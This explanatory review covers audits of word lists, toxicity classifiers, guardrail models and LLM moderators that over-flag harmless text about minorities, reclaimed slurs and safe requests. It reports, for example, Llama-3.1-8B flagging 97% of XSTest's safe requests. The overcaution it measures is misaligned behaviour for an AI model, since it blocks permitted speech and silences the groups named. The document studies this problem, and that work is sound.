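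They also ran seven filters on web pages from August 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each would remove. The Shutterstock list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions, depending on the person's sex and origin. A refined Hatebase list and the three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1%. Both lists and all three classifiers removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men from the same part of the world, except that Perspective removed 0.11% of mentions of each sex from formerly colonized countries. Pornographic actors were the largest occupational group among the Western women whose mentions were removed.

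Some of the most common matches were only loosely related to abuse. The Shutterstock list most often matched "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Every sentence in the test named a person, so some of the matches for "dick" were probably men called Dick. The five most common matches for the Hatebase list included "slave" and "blacks", but also "married to" and "of white".

Quality classifiers removed far more than word lists did, from 11% to 45% of mentions, but they did not target abuse. The classifier modeled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that another filter had marked as harmful. A developer who replaces a word list with such a classifier may lose much more text and still keep most of the abuse.

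Some developers still use word lists. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small German-first language model for phones, whose developers filter text with the German and English versions of the Shutterstock list. They drop a text only if profane words make up more than a set share of it, so one swear word no longer removes a novel. This rule is stricter on short texts, where a single word makes up a larger share.

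Developers have also written new lists for other purposes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used one to remove stories about AI turning against people. The list matched all 230 such documents in a labeled test set while removing less than 10% of the training data. It also removed technical documents on science, software and biology. A developer can tune a list to miss almost nothing, but the list will then also remove harmless text on the same subject.

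Replacing a word list with a model doesn't guarantee fairer results. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied a filter that keeps an image and its caption if CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI, scores them as a close match. That step uses no word list, yet the filter excluded data about LGBTQ+ people at a higher rate.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrail models

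In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared filters for training text with the guardrail models that developers run once a language model is in use. They ran two word lists, two classifiers and three guardrail models on sentences from the web that mentioned a gender or a region. The table gives the share of sentences each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
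|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT (classifier) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The Shutterstock list and all three guardrail models flagged transgender mentions at least about 1.5 times as often as cisgender ones. The Hatebase list flagged cisgender mentions more often, which Stranisci and colleagues attribute to its lack of words about transgender people.

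Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the rates don't show how likely a filter is to remove an ordinary sentence about a transgender person. Suppose, for example, that the filters together flag 200 of 1,000 sentences that mention cisgender people and 100 of 1,000 that mention transgender people. If the Shutterstock list flags 48.5% of those 200 and 76.8% of those 100, it flags 97 sentences about cisgender people and 77 about transgender people. Its rate is then higher for transgender mentions among flagged sentences but lower among all sentences.

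The published rates don't entirely fit that description of the sample. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%. The team may have used a different threshold to select the sentences than to calculate the rates in the table. Either way, the sample is very different from ordinary text, where Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the Shutterstock list removed no more than 4.2% of mentions of any group.

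The sentences about each group also differ in more than the group's name. If web pages that mention transgender people are more often pornographic, a list of sexual words will flag them more often even if it contains no identity terms. A similar difference in content may explain the results for Central America, where the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of sentences and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%. Rates that high suggest that the sample contained many near-identical adverts, rather than that the filters generally flag the word "Guatemalan". An identity-swap test could separate these explanations, but this audit didn't include one.

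Stranisci and colleagues also found that the guardrail models' verdicts were associated with matches on the Shutterstock list. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was about 0.50 for MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 for Llama Guard. The models may be reacting to the same words, but Qwen3Guard is also supposed to flag sexual content, so it should agree to some extent with a list of sexual words even if it reads every sentence correctly. The table also counts Qwen3Guard's intermediate verdict, "controversial", as unsafe, which raises its rates.

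The guardrail models flagged a much smaller share of the sentences that no filter had flagged. Of these 257,210 sentences, each model classified between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe, or 1.5% to 4.2%. Most of those Llama Guard flagged involved privacy or intellectual property, which no toxicity list covers. Three-quarters of those MD-Judge flagged involved toxicity or the representation of groups, so if its classifications were right, all four filters had missed 2,948 such sentences.

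### What the annotators would keep

Two linguistics undergraduates read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those a guardrail model had flagged. One such sentence, apparently from a review, describes "a blonde baby dyke and the African-American drag queen" as compelling characters.

These percentages are weaker evidence of error than they appear. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which filters and guardrail models disagreed, where at least one system is likely to be wrong. The students also rarely chose to remove any sentence, flagged or not. Their 85% agreement and kappa of 0.46 imply that each would have removed only about a sixth of the 500. Without knowing what share of unflagged sentences the students would have kept, readers can't tell from the 88.5% whether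 they were more likely to remove flagged ones.

The students could keep a sentence they thought harmful, because the question asked them to weigh the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have removed 41 sentences that treated sex workers as commodities, but kept 22 others to preserve sex workers' visibility, including an advert for "call girls in Hyderabad". The most common reasons for keeping a sentence were practical information (76 cases) and political viewpoints (54). Many disagreements were therefore about what training text is for, and a more accurate toxicity detector wouldn't settle them.

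### Benefits and costs of filtering training text

Word lists cost little to run and give predictable results, both in filtering training text and in moderation. Dodge and colleagues could reconstruct what had been filtered out of C4 because the rule and the list were public, whereas nobody outside a company can do this for a private classifier. Removing toxic text also makes a model's output less toxic. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) confirmed this for toxicity filters on two corpora, but found that quality filters made output more toxic.

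There is less evidence for word lists in particular. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, trained models on unfiltered text, on text filtered with a word list, and on text that had also passed a second filter. For the second filter, they wrote short racist and nationalist statements, had a language model estimate how likely each was to follow the opening of a page, and removed pages where the likelihood was high. Models trained with both filters produced less toxic output than models trained with the list alone, so the list had left harmful text in place. They had also edited the list so that it would not remove pages merely for containing words such as "Asian".

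The second filter was imprecise too. Reviewers judged 83% of the pages it flagged for removal to be harmless, and another 6% to be counter-speech or explanations of a sensitive subject. Only 9% were harmful, compared with 0.7% of the pages it kept. Harmful pages, like toxic posts, are rare, which kept precision low.

Filtering made models somewhat worse at ordinary language. On a test of predicting a passage's last word, one of Ngo and colleagues' small models scored 49.0% after training on unfiltered text and 46.2% after training on text filtered with the list. A gap remained when test passages containing listed words were excluded, so unfamiliar swear words weren't the reason.

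*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) tested a strict classifier filter, which removed pages from C4 based on their Perspective toxicity scores. Training on the filtered text raised a model's prediction error by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic. Overall, the model predicted text about as well as one a third of its size trained on unfiltered text. At the time, Perspective gave high scores to many harmless sentences about minorities, so the filter may have worsened prediction more for text by and about them. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites two 2021 studies that found such effects on minority dialects and identity mentions.

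A model trained on less abuse is also worse at recognizing it. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a toxicity classifier built on the filtered model had an F1 score of 0.73, a drop of 0.05. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found a similar loss. This affects moderation because developers build guardrail models from language models. A filter that removes counter-speech and quoted abuse removes the examples that show how context changes a word's meaning.

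*Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests why filtering works better against some dangers than others. In its experiments, models trained without texts related to biological weapons lacked knowledge of the subject even when people tried to retrain them. The paper speculates that toxicity is different because being rude requires no specialized knowledge. It cites earlier work in which models trained on some harmful text turned out safer.

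Developers who still want to filter can remove parts of a page instead of all of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from language models. Filtering individual tokens reduced that knowledge as much as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities. If the same holds for toxicity, a long interview could stay in the corpus without its one abusive line. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) instead rewrites toxic passages before training. Models trained on the rewritten text were much less toxic, but their writing was slightly worse. A rewriting program still has to identify which passages are toxic, so it could mistake a reclaimed slur for abuse and replace it with a politer word that the speaker didn't choose.

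## Whether language models still over-flag identity mentions

Websites increasingly moderate with language models, which are given a policy in plain language and process the whole text. Recent tests suggest that capable models now rarely flag a sentence just because it names a minority. But they still often flag reclaimed slurs, and some miss attacks on women even though they flag the same words when aimed at another group.

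### One sentence, seven groups

The cleanest test changes only the group's name. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used the 421 HateCheck templates (325 hateful and 96 harmless) that have identical wording for all seven of its groups. In September 2026 they gave the sentences to four models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) and asked for a label and a short reason. On HateCheck as a whole, every model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases, was above 0.95.

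To isolate the effect of the name, they calculated an excess error for each group g:

Δ(g) = (1/T) × Σ [e(t, g) − average of e(t, h) over the other six groups h]

Here e(t, g) is 1 if the model misclassifies template t when it names group g, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over T templates, which are either all hateful, to measure excess missed attacks, or all harmless, to measure excess wrong flags.

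Suppose a model is tested on four hateful templates, each aimed in turn at women and six other groups. In the first, it misses only the attack on women, so the difference is 1. In the second, it misses the attacks on women and three of the other groups, so the difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It makes no errors on the last two. The excess is the average difference, 1.5/4, or 37.5 percentage points. This equals the miss rate for women (50%) minus the miss rate for the other groups (12.5%), and the comparison is fair because every group appears in the same sentences.

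Over all of HateCheck, GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless cases about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. But HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups, and they account for 8 of GLM's 13 wrong flags on cases about Black people. On the 96 shared templates, where the wording is the same for each group, the gap shrank to 3.6 points, or about three and a half sentences. The 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points, so GLM may react to the mention of Black people, but the evidence is weak. Most of the other gaps in wrong flags also shrank towards zero on these templates.

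Excess error compares minorities only with each other, so a model that flagged every harmless mention of all seven groups would score zero. None of the four models did this. Their lowest balanced accuracy was 0.953, so none can have been wrong on more than about 9% of the harmless cases. Many of the errors also had nothing to do with group names. All four models misclassified the same 26 cases, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of targets that HateCheck doesn't protect, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck counts such insults as non-hateful, though many websites would want to remove them.

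Newer language models do much better than the classifiers of 2020. Perspective then flagged 84% of the replies that quoted hate speech to oppose it. MiniMax, the model that Wang and Song single out for this mistake, flagged 27 of 173, or 16%. However, HateCheck's sentences have been public for years, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

### Missed attacks on women

Differences between groups were clearer for attacks. Hy4 missed attacks on women 8.3 points more often than the same attacks on other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. GLM's gap was 1.6 points, and MiniMax's was too small to distinguish from zero. Judging by the published figures, on the templates where Hy4's answers varied by group, it missed 30 attacks on women, 15 on immigrants and three or four on the other five groups combined.

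The models' stated reasons varied with the group named. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but it called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. In 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the attack on women, it said the sentence was personal or did not target a group, but cited a protected group when explaining its answer to a matching sentence. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but a moderator who relied on these explanations would judge the same sentence differently depending on the group it named.

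Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gaps for women fell only to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4's explanations for some of the new errors cited this omission. Like a word list, a written policy may therefore fail to protect groups that its writers leave out.

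The classifier trained on the Davidson tweets had a similar gap for women, probably because of its raters' labels, but nobody has shown that the gap in the new models has the same cause. Someone who used Hy4 to compare how much abuse different groups receive would undercount abuse of women, and could not detect the error from the high overall accuracy.

### Small models and commercial services

Weaker models can still fail badly on harmless text about minorities. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested open models on about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, with equal or nearly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. The balance matters because a model that flags everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful items.

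One of the seven sources is ToxiGen, the collection of machine-written statements about minorities. In one harmless item, the writer says that coming out to their parents was hard but also "the most freeing thing i have ever done". Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged it. The sentence doesn't name any group, so a word list containing "gay" and "lesbian" would not have flagged it. Another small model, OLMo-2-7B, made the opposite mistake by failing to flag a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

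In an earlier audit, *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) used ToxiGen to test five commercial moderation services. They sent the services about five million queries between March and August 2024. The table combines the ToxiGen results from both studies.

| System | Study | Harmless statements flagged | Harmful statements missed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hu | 94% | 1% |
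| Mistral-7B | Hu | 61% | 0% |
| Google Natural Language | Hartmann and colleagues | 39% | 36% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Hu | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hu | 19% | 5% |
| Microsoft Azure | Hartmann and colleagues | 16% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hu | 12% | 28% |
| Amazon Comprehend | Hartmann and colleagues | 7% | 52% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Hartmann and colleagues | 6% | 54% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Hu | 1% | 72% |
| Perspective | Hartmann and colleagues | 1% | 75% |

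The table gives 54% as the share of statements OpenAI missed. *Lost in Moderation* reports 33%, but its accuracy figure for the same balanced data implies 54%. Small differences between the studies mean little, because Hu used 200 statements and Hartmann and colleagues used 7,800.

Perspective and OLMo hardly ever flagged a harmless statement about a minority, mainly because they flagged so little. Both missed at least half of the harmful statements. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest of the open models, had the best balance between the two kinds of error and classified 88% of the statements correctly.

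Llama also over-flagged harmless text on other subjects. It flagged 97% of the harmless items in XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous, and every harmless item in a test about everyday morality. Part of the cause was the prompt's format, in which answer A meant "flag" and answer B meant "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false positive rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. Hu didn't repeat this check on ToxiGen, so Llama's 94% there reflects a weak model and a particular prompt more than mentions of minorities. Mistral is more likely to have a problem with identity mentions, since its 61% on ToxiGen is well above its average of 40%, although it did slightly worse on one of the other benchmarks.

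Hu also tested four guardrail models and GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from OpenAI, but the paper gives only their averages across benchmarks.

| System | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% |
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% |

These averages mix statements about minorities with attempts to trick chatbots and requests for dangerous advice, so they don't measure how often the systems flag identity mentions. A guardrail model with a low average could still flag transgender people's writing too often, as the audit of web text suggested some might.

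### What set off the commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues also ran a swap test on about 35,000 pairs of sentences, some from templates and some from real posts. The sentences in each pair differed only in whether they named a minority or a majority group. Harmless sentences mostly scored higher when they named a minority. The effect was strongest for LGBTQ+ people. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences with "gay" scored on average 0.24 higher than the majority version, but those with "LGBTQ+" scored only 0.05 higher. Sentences naming Latino people often scored lower than the same sentences with "white". OpenAI's service had the smallest gaps overall.

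A difference of 0.24 can push a harmless sentence over a threshold, but doesn't always. This may be one reason these results look worse than Wang and Song's, which count only changed verdicts. The services were also at least two years older, and Wang and Song didn't compare minorities with majorities.

A high false positive rate for a group doesn't always come from the group's name. On a balanced set of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jews, Google's service flagged 385, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. It also had very high error rates on statements about Muslims, yet the swap test found little bias against the word "Muslim". Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have raised the scores.

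The researchers masked words in many combinations to estimate how much each one added to a text's score, then read 928 wrongly flagged texts. They attributed between 6% (Perspective) and 27% (Microsoft) of each service's wrong flags to a group's name in an otherwise neutral sentence. Slurs accounted for 5% to 23%, and the rest included counter-speech, dialect and factual descriptions. These shares are approximate because some categories overlap and the two people who sorted the texts agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.61).

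The choice of threshold can bring over-flagging back. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated an earlier study of hate speech detectors and set each detector's threshold to maximize its overall F1 score. Nearly all the detectors then flagged many harmless texts about gay people, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". The original study did not find this problem, so Becker and colleagues attribute it to their thresholds. This suggests that many harmless sentences with "gay" still score close to the cutoff, so a threshold that improves overall F1 can misclassify them.

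### Slurs remain much harder

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models, four moderation systems and Perspective on 300 posts containing reclaimed or hostile slurs. The posts were split evenly among the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each post, and a majority of them judged the slur to be reclaimed in about 59% of posts.

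A program that labeled every use "reclaimed" would therefore be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's current moderation system did better, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. Across the three slurs, Cohen's kappa between the systems and the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. On the n-word, almost every system agreed with the community less often than expected by chance. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, as a list of slurs would. However, its developers built it to judge requests to a chatbot, not social media posts.

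Agreement was low partly because the models lacked information that the annotators had. The annotators assumed that the writer belonged to the group, but the paper doesn't describe instructing the models to do the same. Dorn and colleagues found that this assumption changes most verdicts, so a model without it can reasonably disagree with the labels. Almost half of the posts also came from DynaHate, which is deliberately difficult. Still, a website usually doesn't know the writer's identity either, so it should expect similar errors.

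Adding a sentence to the policy can reduce false flags. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was not a violation, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its F1 score for recognizing reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the change could also make it miss more real abuse. Definitions also helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2, but Llama 3.1 did worse with them. The models repeated the definitions in their explanations whichever answer they gave.

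All four general models are from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but GLM's eight wrong flags on reclaimed slurs show that the problem had not disappeared by September 2026.

### False alarms without offensive words

In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether offensive words cause all the errors GPT-4o makes when it flags harmless comments as toxic. If they did, a developer could fix the errors by teaching the model to ignore those words. The researchers collected comments that human raters had judged harmless and had a smaller model sort them by whether they contained an insult, slur or swear word. They then asked GPT-4o whether each comment was toxic.

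| Dataset | Flagged, with an offensive term | Flagged, without one | Share of wrong flags without one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IsHate | 73% | 8% | 26% |
| SBIC | 36% | 7% | 42% |
| Civil Comments | 49% | 6% | 70% |

The paper reports that about half of the wrong flags fell on comments without an offensive term. In its counts, the share ranges more widely, from 26% to 70% with this question and from 15% to 52% when GPT-4o rated toxicity on a five-point scale and ratings of 4 or more counted as flags. The share is highest in Civil Comments because few of its harmless comments contain an offensive term. Harmless comments with such a term were five to nine times as likely to be flagged as those without one. Removing trigger words would therefore prevent many errors but leave thousands of others in these datasets.

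The remaining errors aren't necessarily about identity. Neutral group names didn't count as offensive terms, so comments with "gay" or "Muslim" are mixed into the second group, and Wang and colleagues don't count them separately.

They looked for patterns in topics instead. For short harmless comments without offensive terms, they asked GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B who had probably written each one and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", which GPT-4 Turbo had flagged, its answer was a participant in a heated online debate. A program then measured whether the answer was closer in meaning to a topic, such as politics, than the comment itself was. For each topic, the researchers calculated

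Index = share of comments where the answer was closer − share where it was further away

and subtracted the index for correctly passed comments from the index for wrongly flagged ones. If the answers were closer to politics for 80% of the flagged comments and further away for 20%, the index would be 0.6. If the shares for passed comments were 60% and 40%, their index would be 0.2 and the difference 0.4.

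Debate, conspiracy and politics had some of the largest differences. The differences for racial groups were much smaller, and the one for Black people was near zero in all three models. These results show which topics accompany wrong flags, but they don't show that the topics caused the errors, because the models generated the situations.

Wang and colleagues tested causes more directly in a second experiment, which put an introduction in front of 5,000 harmless comments, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:". Compared with a neutral introduction, this one raised the false positive rate from 1.0% to 2.1% in GPT-3.5 and from 5.6% to 6.6% in Llama. The increase in GPT-4 was less than 0.2 points. Political framing therefore has a small effect, at least in the older models. None of the introductions mentioned race, religion or sexual orientation, so the experiment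 can't show whether those topics have a similar effect.

### The newest models

The tests of newer American models are less precise about identity. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, to relabel about 7,800 machine-written texts that people had already labeled. The texts covered 34 identity groups. The model called 748 harmless texts hateful (about 18% of the harmless texts) and 270 hateful texts harmless (about 7% of the hateful ones).

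Its F1 score was 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for texts about Black people, compared with 0.96 for texts about Christians. But the texts differed between groups, so the gap may come from their content rather than the group's name. Disagreements with the human labels were most common on the output of OPT, an older model. Smaller models sometimes wrote nonsense, Becker and colleagues note, and such text has no clear right label.

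None of these studies tested the strongest current models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google on harmless mentions of minorities. The four models that Wang and Song tested are the best available guide, but a different company's training could produce different gaps. Testing the newer models would be cheap, because HateCheck is public and the 421 templates with seven group names each make only 2,947 short prompts per model. Hu has released every model's answer to every item, so anyone can already calculate how often GPT-5.4-mini and the guardrail models flagged the harmless ToxiGen statements.
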